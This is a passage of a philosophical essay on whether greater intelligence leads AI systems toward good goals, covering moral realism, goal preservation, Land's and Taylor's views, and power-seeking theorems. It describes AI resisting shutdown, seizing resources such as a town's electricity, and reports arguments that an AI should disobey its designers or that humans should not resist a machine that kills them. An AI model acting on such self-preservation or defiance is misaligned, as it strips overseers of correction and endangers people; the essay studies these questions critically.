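The views behind the argument are not fringe ones. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, known as the PhilPapers survey. These are its results for metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
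| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

If metaethicists' views on moral realism and internalism were statistically independent, about 27% would accept both (0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.269). Dung expects the true share to be lower because realists are more likely than others to be externalists, who think a person can sincerely judge an act right without any motivation to do it.

These figures are shares of opinion, so the 27% is not the probability that realism and internalism are both true. Even if it were, the argument would also require that moral truths be knowable and that moral motivation outweigh other goals. The 41% who lean towards internalism probably include people who accept only a conditional form, which does not support the argument.

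In *Superintelligence 9*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one writer leans towards a version of this argument but grants that realism and internalism both face many decent objections. The writer would still proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the risks are so large.

### Rational agreement without independent moral facts

Intelligent agents might agree about morality even if no moral facts exist apart from what agents want. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has thought hard enough to make their desires coherent. Smith expects that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any situation. If he is right, a superintelligence that was rational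 in this sense would want what we would want if we were fully rational too.

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that values depend on the agent who has them, gives a counterexample in a 2009 essay. She borrows Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary agent whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts, including exactly how torture feels to his victims, and his desires do not conflict. Street sees no reason why further thought would lead him to stop. She accepts that he would be very unlike any real human, but if he is even possible, rational agents need not agree on values.

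The disagreement between Smith and Street depends largely on what "fully rational" means. If it means having true beliefs and coherent desires, Caligula seems to be fully rational, and Smith's prediction fails. If it also rules out wanting others to suffer for its own sake, a machine could be excellent at science and planning without being fully rational, and its intelligence would not guarantee that it agreed with us.

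Street's essay also defends Parfit's man with his strange attitude to Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that disagrees with her, describes one of her readings of the case. On Monday the man is happy to book an agonizing operation for Tuesday, but at midnight his preferences change and he regrets it, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. If this is why he seems irrational, the example doesn't help Bentham's Bulldog much, because a machine that always wants paperclips has no such conflict among its preferences.

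### Would people with power converge on the good?

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask a related question about people in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Would most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it? Moorhouse and MacAskill call this outcome "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence" and think it is unlikely. A surprising number of people who read their drafts expected it, and so thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about an excellent future.

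Convergence requires people to have a demanding motivation. They must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes that this is best. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch to it, or she might keep helping the poor because that is what she cares about. She has the required motivation only if she would switch, and few people seem to be like that. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on a stranger instead, but most people would still buy the present.

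If moral realism is true, future people are more likely to reach the same correct beliefs about morality. But those beliefs would probably strike most people as very strange, and acting on them could mean giving up much of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a problem whether or not believing that something is right motivates people to do it. If it does, people who suspect they would dislike the truth have a reason not to learn it, as someone might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Otherwise, they can learn the truth and carry on as before. A paperclip-making AI could also avoid studying ethics if it expected the knowledge to make it want fewer paperclips.

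If moral realism is false, people have no independent moral truth to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would agree even after correcting their factual mistakes and thinking everything through, because ethics has many "free parameters", or questions that logic and evidence leave open. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. People would also have to decide how to reason, such as how much weight to give their first intuitions, and different choices could lead to different answers.

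Current agreement about morality is only weak evidence that smarter minds would agree about it. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but both are useful for almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue their final goals more directly, the agreement may disappear. Someone who wants only pleasure might choose a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which would look empty to someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying one's desires.

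Moral progress may not continue by itself either. Much of the past progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organized. Chickens cannot do this, and people might design digital minds that never complain, however badly they are treated.

A richer world may be somewhat more generous, since people who have everything they want for themselves can afford to help others. But greater wealth also gives people new things to want for themselves. The essay roughly estimates that today's billionaires own $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The money people do spend on ideals may also go to misguided ones.

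These arguments are less damaging to accelerationism than they may seem, because Moorhouse and MacAskill set a very high standard. They ask whether people will reach a "mostly-great future", which achieves most of the value that any future could. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that a future in which humanity survives will have 5–10% of the value it could have had. Many accelerationists would be delighted with a future that he thinks falls far short, such as one in which everyone is rich and healthy but overlooks the suffering of digital minds. The essay does give accelerationists reason to doubt that intelligent people will agree on the good and pursue it, even with superintelligent advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargains between people who still disagree.

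### Would the moral truth favour human survival?

Even if a superintelligence discovered the moral truth and acted on it, humans might not survive, because moral realism leaves open which moral claims are true. If we should maximize total happiness, the machine might replace us with happier minds, as in the earlier example. If each person instead has a right not to be killed, even for the sake of a much better world, the machine would leave us alive. We don't know which of these a superintelligence would discover.

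Bentham's Bulldog accepts this consequence, saying that if it really is good for a machine to kill us, we should be killed. Dung also says in a footnote that we probably ought not to resist in that case. This may be right, but few people would support building AI faster on these terms. An accelerationist who promises people abundance needs the moral truth to be good for humans, as well as knowable and motivating.

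A moral machine could also conflict with people in less drastic ways. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to. A machine that agreed might shut down the farms. Sekatskaya argues that an AI would be morally obliged to disobey its designers if it discovered that the values they gave it were wrong. She expects it to reject any values that treat it as a mere tool. Andreessen hopes for machines that "work for us", but a machine that did what was right might refuse to.

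Developers could also try to give an AI the final goal of doing whatever is morally right, an option Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence*. The AI would then have that goal by design, and its intelligence would help it work out what is right. But the developers would have to instil the goal successfully, which is the kind of work the convergence assumption was meant to make unnecessary.

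## Does reflection improve an agent's goals?

People sometimes think about what they want and decide that they should want something else. A man who has spent twenty years trying to get rich may conclude that money isn't worth so much of his life. He may reach this conclusion just by noticing that his goals conflict, or that he took one of them from his father without examining it, so he doesn't have to discover a moral fact. If more intelligent agents reflect in this way more often and better, their final goals could improve with their intelligence, whether or not moral realism is true.

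Reflection supports the accelerationist's case only if it changes an agent's final goals for the better. Many AI safety researchers doubt that a highly intelligent agent would let its final goals change at all.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Their usual illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi does not want anyone to die, and he predicts that taking the pill would lead him to kill people, so he refuses. He would be content with his new goal if he took it, but he judges the pill by the goals he has now.

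By the same reasoning, an agent would also keep a goal that nobody admires. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the example of an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. If it could make ten million of either a year, keeping its goal scores ten million and switching scores zero.

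Häggström supposes that the paperclip maker could switch its goal to preserving ecosystems. Most people would think this a better goal, but the machine would still compare the two by how many paperclips each leads to. An agent with almost any final goal has a reason to keep that goal, because it is more likely to achieve it if its future self is still pursuing it. Researchers call this instrumental goal "goal integrity".

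Häggström allows for exceptions in some strategic situations. Suppose a more intelligent machine can read the paperclip maker's source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If disobeying would result in fewer paperclips than obeying, the paperclip maker's present goal gives it a reason to abandon that goal. But the same kind of threat could turn a machine that protects ecosystems into one that makes paperclips, so the result depends on the stronger machine's goal.

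### When goals stay fixed and when they drift

Omohundro made the general argument for goal preservation in 2008. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned it into mathematics and looked for cases in which it fails. In a simplified form, an agent that is thinking of replacing its goal function U<sub>now</sub> with U<sub>new</sub> should compare

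Σ P(*o* | replace) U<sub>now</sub>(*o*) with Σ P(*o* | keep) U<sub>now</sub>(*o*).

The probabilities on the left account for the change in the agent's behavior once it has the new function. Both sides use the present function to score the outcomes.

An agent that used U<sub>new</sub> on the left would choose very differently. It could pick a function that gives every possible outcome the highest score, and then do nothing. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function. ("Harmless" here means that the agent's goals stay as they are, which is no comfort if they were bad to begin with.)

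Not every AI system works this way. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) divides the conditions into three and gives examples of systems that may not meet them:

1. The agent predicts possible futures and evaluates them with its present utility function. "Model-free" agents, which learn which actions pay off without predicting what the actions will lead to, do not.
2. The agent can predict how a change to itself would affect its later behaviour. Agents that use Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, cannot.
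3. The reward function does not itself favour self-modification. It may do so if the system had to learn its reward function.

An agent may also try to keep its goals and fail. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents that are not perfectly rational. Their goals can deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves if they do not always choose the best available action. Inaccurate knowledge of the world does not by itself make their goals drift.

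This can happen quickly. If each round of changes preserved 99% of an agent's commitment to its original goal (an invented figure), only about 37% would be left after 100 rounds (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37), and less than 1% after 500. A very capable agent might prevent this by keeping a copy of its original self and checking every new version against it.

So the standard argument doesn't show that every advanced AI will keep its goals. But goal drift caused by careless changes doesn't support the case for accelerating AI, because an agent can lose the goal of curing diseases this way just as easily as the goal of making paperclips.

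### Land's pill

Land thinks the story of Gandhi and the murder pill is "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought". In "Will-to-Think", a post on his blog, he imagines offering Gandhi a different pill. It would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change what he wants, perhaps radically, in ways nobody can foresee. Gandhi could think these changes through only after taking the pill.

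Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. Anyone who doesn't answer no, he says, takes a position that is "self-destructively contradictory, and actually (historically) unsustainable". His argument seems to be this:

1. We can decide whether to trust thinking only by thinking about it.
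2. Someone who refuses the pill to protect their present values trusts those values more than they trust thinking.
3. They reached this decision by thinking, so they relied on the very thing they claim not to trust.
4. Over time, people who are unwilling to think also lose to people who are willing.

This is partly right, because current human values give little guidance on most of what a far more intelligent being could do. Jessica Taylor, who is inclined to agree with Land about the pill, asks how a rabbit would want to arrange the stars. A rabbit has no view, and it could form one only by becoming a creature that can think about stars. That creature would probably want many things that no rabbit wants. If we never let our values change, we might be in the same position as the rabbit.

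However, the second step is a mistake. Gandhi can trust thinking and still doubt that all of the pill's effects on his values will come from thinking. The pill might make him better at mathematics and, as a side effect, less troubled by other people's pain. He would presumably be content with his new values, but he would also be content after taking the murder pill. He therefore can't tell from his later approval whether he has learned something or the drug has just altered him.

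People often use their judgement to decide when they shouldn't rely on it. A surgeon who has been awake for thirty hours may work out that she is too tired to operate. She isn't contradicting herself, even though she is tired when she reaches that conclusion.

Gandhi can treat Land's pill as an ordinary risky decision. Suppose that his present work does 1 unit of good. If he takes the pill and keeps his values, he will do 10 units of good, but if it makes him cruel he will use his new intelligence to do 20 units of harm. If *q* is the probability that it makes him cruel, he should take it when

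10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* > 1,

which means when *q* is less than 30%. He would take the pill if the risk were 10% and refuse it if the risk were 50%. He relies on thinking in both cases, so his refusal is no more contradictory than his acceptance.

Land also describes the choice as "Boolean", meaning that Gandhi must either take the pill or refuse it. A commenter on Taylor's review of Land's blog pointed out that Gandhi has other options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to disrupt his values. He could first try to work out what it means to preserve a value, or which ways of thinking tend to reach correct conclusions in philosophy.

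Taylor replied that thinking hard about such questions would itself change Gandhi's values in practice. The commenter was not convinced, because some people who think about the nature of morality decide that there are no moral facts and that they should keep the values they have. They may be overconfident, but they show that we don't yet know whether thinking correctly about morality has to change anyone's values. Taylor may still be right about most people, but Gandhi could stop reflecting at any point, look at how his values had changed and decide whether to go on, which he cannot do with Land's pill.

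The fourth step concerns who wins, and does not depend on the alleged contradiction. Land writes that "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself". That might give that side an advantage, though Taylor suspects that people devoted to thinking could be less ready for a fight. Even if Land is right about who will win, he hasn't given anyone else a reason to want that outcome. A critique of Land in Triple Ampersand (2025) rejects this "promotion of destiny into warrant", which treats the claim that something is bound to happen as a justification for it.

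### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor agrees with Land that intelligence tends to change what agents want, but doesn't think it leads them all to the same goals. The "diagonality thesis" is her name for the view that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. (Land calls his alternative to orthogonality a "diagonal", but Taylor could not find an exact statement of it in his writing.) Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that both diagonality and strong orthogonality are false.

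Orthogonality takes its name from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent can become more intelligent without changing its goal. In Taylor's view, the goal also shifts as intelligence increases, and agents that start with different goals may still differ afterward. She very roughly guesses that the true relation is about three degrees away from fully diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what this number would measure.

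Her best argument begins with the fact that no real agent has the computing power to maximize expected utility exactly in a complicated world, as the factory planner does in a simple one. Agents with little intelligence will therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences that no single goal function can describe.

An agent might prefer helping people to making paperclips, making paperclips to protecting forests, and protecting forests to helping people. Suppose it has a ticket that lets it make paperclips, and it will pay a coin to exchange any ticket for one it prefers. It pays one coin for a ticket to help people, another for a ticket to protect forests, and a third to get its paperclip ticket back. It has lost three coins and gained nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the problem and change its preferences.

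This is a real case of intelligence changing what an agent wants, but the agent can repair its preferences by reversing any one of the three:

| Preference it reverses | New order, from most to least preferred |
|---|---|
| Forests over people | People, paperclips, forests |
| People over paperclips | Paperclips, forests, people |
| Paperclips over forests | Forests, people, paperclips |

All three orders are consistent, and none of them lets anyone drain the agent's money through a series of trades. Requiring consistency therefore doesn't favour the order that puts people first.

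Taylor makes a similar point with logical induction, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a theorem prover settles more questions. Some of these statements can't be proved or disproved, and the algorithm could end up giving one of them almost any probability that fits its other beliefs. The probability changes as the algorithm does more mathematics, but it doesn't move toward a single correct answer. Taylor thinks some of an intelligent agent's values may change in much the same way.

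These arguments count against strong orthogonality more than the weak form. If agents become more consistent as they become more intelligent, some kinds of preferences are easier to combine with high intelligence than others. But a very intelligent agent could still have a perfectly consistent desire for paperclips. Taylor says she has no good reason to doubt that something close to a stable paperclip maker is possible in theory, though she is much less sure that anyone could build one.

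### New concepts and learned goals

An agent needs concepts to state its goals, and it may replace those concepts as it learns more. Someone whose ontology (her theory of what exists) includes souls might have the final goal of saving them. If she later stops believing in souls, she cannot keep pursuing that goal unchanged. She might decide that she really cared about minds or living bodies, or that she no longer has a goal.

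The second factory planner, which wants as few people as possible in the town to fall ill, could face the same problem. As it learns more medicine, it finds that its idea of illness covers several things. It could count people who suffer, people whose cells work abnormally, or people with a diagnosis in the town's medical records. In the past these groups overlapped so closely that the planner never had to choose between them. If it settles on suffering, it may protect the town better, but if it settles on medical records, it could reach its goal by closing the clinic so that no new diagnoses are recorded.

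Taylor says that nobody has found a satisfactory general way to translate an old goal into a new ontology. She concludes that a more intelligent agent will tend to have different goals, because it will have a more accurate idea of what exists. This seems right for some goals but not all. People who learn from physics that a table is mostly empty space still want tables, because tables still do what people wanted them for. An agent that wants paperclips could likewise keep its goal after a revolution in physics, if it thinks of a paperclip as whatever holds sheets of paper together.

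In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig uses a related idea to challenge the standard argument for stable goals. Researchers usually assume that an AI cannot rationally change its final goal, since the change would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig thinks this relies on questionable assumptions about what goals are. He argues that an AI with general intelligence may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

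A defender of the standard argument can reply that the agent would still use its old goal to choose between new interpretations, wherever that goal settles the choice. This works for the table but not for the town planner, whose old goal doesn't specify which kind of illness counts. So Totschnig seems to be right that some rational agents would change their goals. But the planner could make either suffering or the medical records its new target, and its better understanding of medicine doesn't determine which one it should care about.

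Steve Petersen, also a philosopher, is more hopeful. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), he points out that designers probably couldn't write down a complex final goal in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn it by reasoning about what its own goals are. Petersen adds that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, and that a superintelligence would see this especially clearly. In reasoning about its own goals, it could then end up taking the goals of others into account, which is a large part of acting ethically.

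Petersen is probably right that a system with learned goals would have more reason to examine them than the paperclip maker does. Such a system may also fail to meet the third condition for goal preservation. But an agent can reason carefully about what its goal is without asking whether it is good. For example, a machine that had to learn what its owner wants would study the owner's wishes closely, and might work out that the owner wants to ruin a competitor.

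The absence of a sharp line doesn't settle the matter either. Day turns into night gradually, yet noon is very different from midnight. A superintelligence might likewise see that it differs only gradually from its future selves and its copies, and take their goals as its own, while still treating human goals as remote. Petersen would need some further reason for it to extend its concern to us.

### Trading beliefs against values

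Another of Taylor's arguments for obliqueness depends on an expected-value calculation. An agent must choose between actions *a* and *b* without knowing which of two worlds it lives in. It thinks both are equally likely. Action *a* yields 4 in the first world and 0 in the second, while *b* yields 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The expected value of *a* is ½ × 4 = 2 and that of *b* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, so the agent chooses *a*.

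Now double the weight of the first world and halve all the payoffs in it:

| | Weights of the two worlds | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | ½ and ½ | ½ × 4 = 2 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 |
| Altered agent | 1 and ½ | 1 × 2 = 2 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 |

The new weights add up to 1.5. Dividing both by 1.5 turns them into probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓, and the totals become 1⅓ and 1. The altered agent still chooses *a*, and the ratio between the totals is still four to three.

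The two agents would also make the same choice between any other actions, because doubling a weight and halving the payoff leaves their product unchanged. Someone who saw only an agent's choices could never tell whether it thought the two worlds equally likely, or thought the first more likely but cared less about what happened in it.

Taylor infers that beliefs and values are not cleanly separate. Nobody thinks an agent's beliefs are independent of its intelligence. She argues that if we can describe part of an agent's values as beliefs, it would be strange if its values were independent of its intelligence.

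But the arithmetic alone does not show that learning gives an agent new values. Suppose both agents find evidence that is four times as likely in the second world as in the first. The original agent now gives the worlds probabilities of ⅕ and ⅘, so *a* is worth 0.8 and *b* is worth 2.4. The altered agent gives them probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔, so *a* is worth about 0.67 and *b* is worth 2. Both switch to *b* and value it three times as highly as *a*. They still behave alike because they began with the same behaviour and learn in the same way. These are two descriptions of one pattern of choices, and in each of them learning changes the probabilities but not the payoffs.

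Taylor considers this weaker than her argument from consistency. She expects an opponent to say that some of an agent's beliefs change with reasoning, while others stay fixed and belong with its values. She doubts that anyone can separate the two in a real mind, since what people say they value changes as they argue and read.

### Why change need not be improvement

Taylor's most encouraging observation for the convergence assumption is that people who think harder about values tend to notice more symmetries. For example, someone might at first deny that a perfect copy of her mind on a computer would be conscious, but later decide that the copy doesn't differ from her in any relevant way. Moral reflection can also change how people act, as Taylor illustrates with the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone who sees no important difference between her own pain and a stranger's may well start to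 help strangers.

Noticing a symmetry gives an agent a reason to treat two things alike, but doesn't determine how to treat them. A person who notices that other people's pain is like her own could start caring more about theirs, but she could also remove the inconsistency by caring less about her own. People rarely do that, because they already care about pain. A machine that didn't care about pain would have different symmetries to notice. For example, a machine that had always made paperclips from steel might realize that brass clips hold paper equally well, and start making both.

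A long series of changes can also leave an agent with goals it would originally have hated, even if it approves of every step. The town planner might first decide to count diagnoses because they are easier to measure than suffering. It might then ignore mild illnesses because doctors disagree about them, and later ignore patients who are likely to recover anyway. Each version of the planner could think the next change sensible by its own standards, but the original planner, which wanted people to be well, would not have agreed to the result.

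Taylor does not claim that obliqueness makes superintelligent machines good. One commenter replied that if such machines end up with different values, and only some of them share ours, giving them the right goals is as important as ever. Obliqueness may also make that harder. Taylor compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, where anyone who ignores the current will miss their destination. Developers who trained a machine to care about people would also have to find out what it would care about after becoming much more intelligent and thinking for a long time.

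## Instrumental drives as the goals of all intelligent agents

Even researchers who doubt that intelligent agents will share a final goal expect them to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A machine that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases both have to keep running, and both can use more energy, money and computing power. Many AI safety researchers think these shared goals make intelligent agents dangerous, and Land thinks an intelligent being has no other real purposes.

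### Means that serve almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a machine can have drives that follow from its goals without anyone building them in. A chess-playing robot with no fear of death would still have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while it is off. Extra computers would improve its play, and so would using its existing computers better. The robot therefore has reasons to seek survival, resources, efficiency and greater ability, even though its designers only wanted it to play chess.

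Bostrom generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. He says this holds for a wide range of goals and situations, but not all. For example, a machine whose final goal is to switch itself off has no reason to keep itself running for long. A machine much weaker than the people around it may achieve more of its goals by obeying them than by taking their property.

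Agents with unrelated goals can still conflict. Suppose a power station produces 100 megawatts. A machine that makes paperclips uses 40, a machine that searches for large prime numbers uses 40, and the nearby town uses 20 for its homes and hospital. Each extra megawatt would let the paperclip maker produce 50,000 more paperclips a day, or the prime finder test 2,000 more numbers.

The paperclip maker could make a million more paperclips a day with the town's electricity, and another two million with the prime finder's share. Prime numbers and hospitals don't affect its score, so it could take this electricity without being hostile to either. The prime finder could likewise test 40,000 more numbers a day with the town's share. Each machine also has a reason to disable the other first. They might instead agree to divide the electricity, but the town would get a share only if it had something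 to offer or could defend itself.

The usual reply to people who expect intelligent agents to converge on good ends is that the agents converge on means instead, and that one agent's pursuit of those means can harm everyone else.

Jessica Taylor takes the point further in *Book Review: Xenosystems*, her review of a collection of posts from Land's blog. She thinks a friendly AI and a paperclip maker would agree on most of what to do for millions of years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, collect more of the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would disagree only later, about whether to use all this for something like a human utopia or for enormous paperclip structures. She may be overstating the agreement, since an AI that cared about the people now alive might leave the Earth alone if they asked it to. But if she is right, by the time we could infer much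 about an advanced AI's final goal from what it builds, it would be too late to intervene.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that today's language models have instrumental drives. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and natural selection has given them an urge to survive. A language model produces answers for people and takes its goals from their requests, so Heylighen sees no reason for it to fight for survival or resources. He also argues that no physical computer could evaluate all the possible outcomes of a decision in the real world, and that this rules out instrumental convergence.

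He has a good point about systems that answer one question and stop. However, Omohundro's argument requires only that a system have a goal, and that goal can come from a user. If a user asks a system to run a company for a year, the system will do better if it stays in operation and has money to spend. It can work this out without evaluating every outcome. People save money without knowing everything they will buy with it, and they often save more when the future is uncertain.

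### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that the same means are useful for most goals. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They study agents that always choose the best action in a simplified world with a finite number of states.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, while the right door leads to a room where the agent can still choose between B and C. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes:

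| Top outcome | Possible rankings | Better door |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C or A, C, B | Left |
| B | B, A, C or B, C, A | Right |
| C | C, A, B or C, B, A | Right |

Four of the six rankings favour the right door, even if the agent doesn't value having options. If the right door led to 99 outcomes instead of two, 99% of the possible rankings would favour it. Being switched off is like taking the left door, because it leaves the agent with only one outcome.

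Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. They take a goal function and consider every way of swapping its scores among the outcomes. In worlds with certain symmetries, most of the resulting functions make it best to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

The result assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and that the larger set of options contains something like a copy of the smaller one. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the first assumption, extending the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as people could redirect them towards many different goals. The result also depends on how we count outcomes. The paperclip maker's goal covers the paperclips that exist after someone switches it off, so shutdown can lead to many different outcomes for it, some of them very good.

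The theorems concern the proportion of possible goals that favour staying on. Even if all these assumptions hold, that proportion is not the probability that a real system will resist shutdown, because developers do not choose a goal by shuffling scores at random.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by using decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance, and make choices that give it more choices later. He does not find a similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do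 Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't establish that AI systems are likely to seek power and disempower humanity.

These are good reasons not to treat instrumental convergence as a mathematical law. But random desires are a poor guide to the systems people will build. An agent with random desires might want a particular pebble to stay where it is, and would have little use for money. Companies and governments want systems that make profits, win wars or discover drugs, and money and computing power help with all three. So instrumental convergence could hold for most of the goals developers choose, even if it fails for most possible goals.

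### Land's reversal

Land holds that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes because, he argues, nature produces final values only through the "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, of instrumental ones. In "Against Orthogonality" he also argues that looking outside nature for other purposes has no chance of success, and he objects to treating intelligence as a tool for values that originate elsewhere.

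In one of Heylighen's examples, an animal spits out a bitter berry. Bitterness is often a sign of poison, so animals that disliked it survived more often. The animal knows nothing about poison and dislikes the taste for its own sake. Pollack finds it plausible that altruism, justice and love have a similar history, since they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But he calls Land's dismissal of purposes outside nature a "statement of faith", because Land cannot know that no such purposes exist.

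Even if Land is right that final values grew out of means, it does not follow that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes. Suppose that parents love their children only because this love once helped to spread genes. They now love their children for the children's own sake, and to save them many would give up their own survival and resources, which are what Omohundro's drives aim at.

Land's premise also relies on two meanings of "instrumental". Disliking bitterness helped animals reproduce, but they never adopted the dislike as a means to a goal of their own. Omohundro's drives, by contrast, are means an agent chooses to get what it already wants. Evidence that evolution turns useful traits into final values does not show that a planning machine will turn its own means into final goals.

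Engineers also aren't limited by the way nature has produced values. People build bicycles even though no animal has wheels that turn on axles. If the planner described earlier can choose actions by how many paperclips they produce, people can give a machine a final goal that nature never would have produced.

Land also argues in "Stupid Monsters" that an advanced intelligence has to act on itself, so it would examine its values as well as the best way to pursue them. He points out that evolution failed to make humans devote themselves to spreading their genes. Taylor does not think this shows that a paperclip maker is impossible, and notes that Yudkowsky uses the same failure to argue that giving machines the right goals is difficult. The example is also awkward for Land because many people who stopped caring about spreading their genes took up gardening or music instead of pursuing intelligence.

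*Artificial Will*, a chapter published by Urbanomic, uses Friedrich Nietzsche's concept of the will to power to defend a similar view. It argues that anyone who wants anything must also want the means to get it, such as resources, creativity and greater ability. The chapter concludes that acquiring means is "the true transcendental end of intelligence". It argues that Bostrom overlooks this because he relies on the distinction between "is" and "ought", the idea that we cannot work out what we should do from facts alone.

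The argument fails even without that distinction. Agents with different final goals can need the same means, as drivers with different destinations all need fuel. We can tell whether an agent wants something as a means or as a final goal by asking what it would do if it had to choose between that thing and what the thing is useful for. Near the end of the universe, an AI whose final goal was to make paperclips would stop improving itself and turn everything it had into paperclips, whereas an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would keep thinking for as long as it could.

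We also can't infer from a value's history whether anyone ought to hold it. Even if Land is right that our values come only from nature, we could still decide that some natural drives are bad. Pollack says that if there are no purposes beyond nature, he is free to choose his own goals and might choose to love his neighbour.

### The cost of a trivial goal

A more careful argument for Land's conclusion relies on competition. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that very intelligent agents could have strange goals, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. Lumpenspace denies only that trivial goals, such as making paperclips, would last among agents that compete and improve themselves.

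According to lumpenspace, a paperclip maker in such a competition must learn enough science and strategy to win, and must keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It must also keep caring about paperclips after it learns that it got this goal by accident, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. It has to do all this while defending itself against rivals that seek power and intelligence directly and have none of these burdens.

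The obvious reply is that a paperclip maker could do science and collect computers just like its rivals for as long as it needed to, and make paperclips later. The post concedes this but says it explains only how the machine would behave, not whether its goal would survive selection over a long period of change.

How much this matters depends on how much the goal slows the agent's growth. Suppose that two agents start with equal resources. One is devoted to intelligence and grows by 10% a year, while the other makes paperclips and grows by 5%. After a century, the first would have about 105 times the resources of the second. If the paperclip maker instead grew by 9.9% a year, the first would have only about 2.5 times as much even after 1,000 years. Nothing could grow at 10% a year for that long, because it would end up more than 10<sup>41</sup> times its original size. The agents would run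 out of resources long before such a small handicap eliminated the paperclip maker. These growth rates are invented, but the post gives no estimate, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

The post's main evidence is human history. Evolution gave people simple desires for food, sex and status, yet people went on to build rockets, develop category theory and ruin their lives over chess. This is good evidence that goals can broaden as minds become more capable, but not that they broaden in one direction. Taylor's obliqueness thesis, which predicts that goals change without converging, fits the evidence at least as well.

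Commenters raised several other problems:

- **Cheap competitors.** Ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. One commenter suggested that huge numbers of simple programs could beat a few brilliant ones if they copied themselves quickly and stole useful tricks from each other. In reply, lumpenspace said that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.
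- **The price of thinking.** Thinking uses energy, so selection also works against unnecessary intelligence. The winners might be something like locusts, machines just intelligent enough to spread through space and consume everything they find. Defenders of the post answered that intelligence also pays for itself by finding new resources, as it has for humans.
- **Accidental goals.** The post finds it odd that a brilliant machine would never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter expected it to notice and not care. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they love them anyway.

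Another commenter thought the post was attacking a claim that nobody makes. The commenter argued that even strong orthogonality is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch, and that both forms of the thesis are compatible with competition making some goals more likely than others. That is right about the thesis as its defenders define it, but other people read it more broadly. One participant quoted a small poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. The post is a reasonable answer to people who read the thesis that way.

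### Could one system win early?

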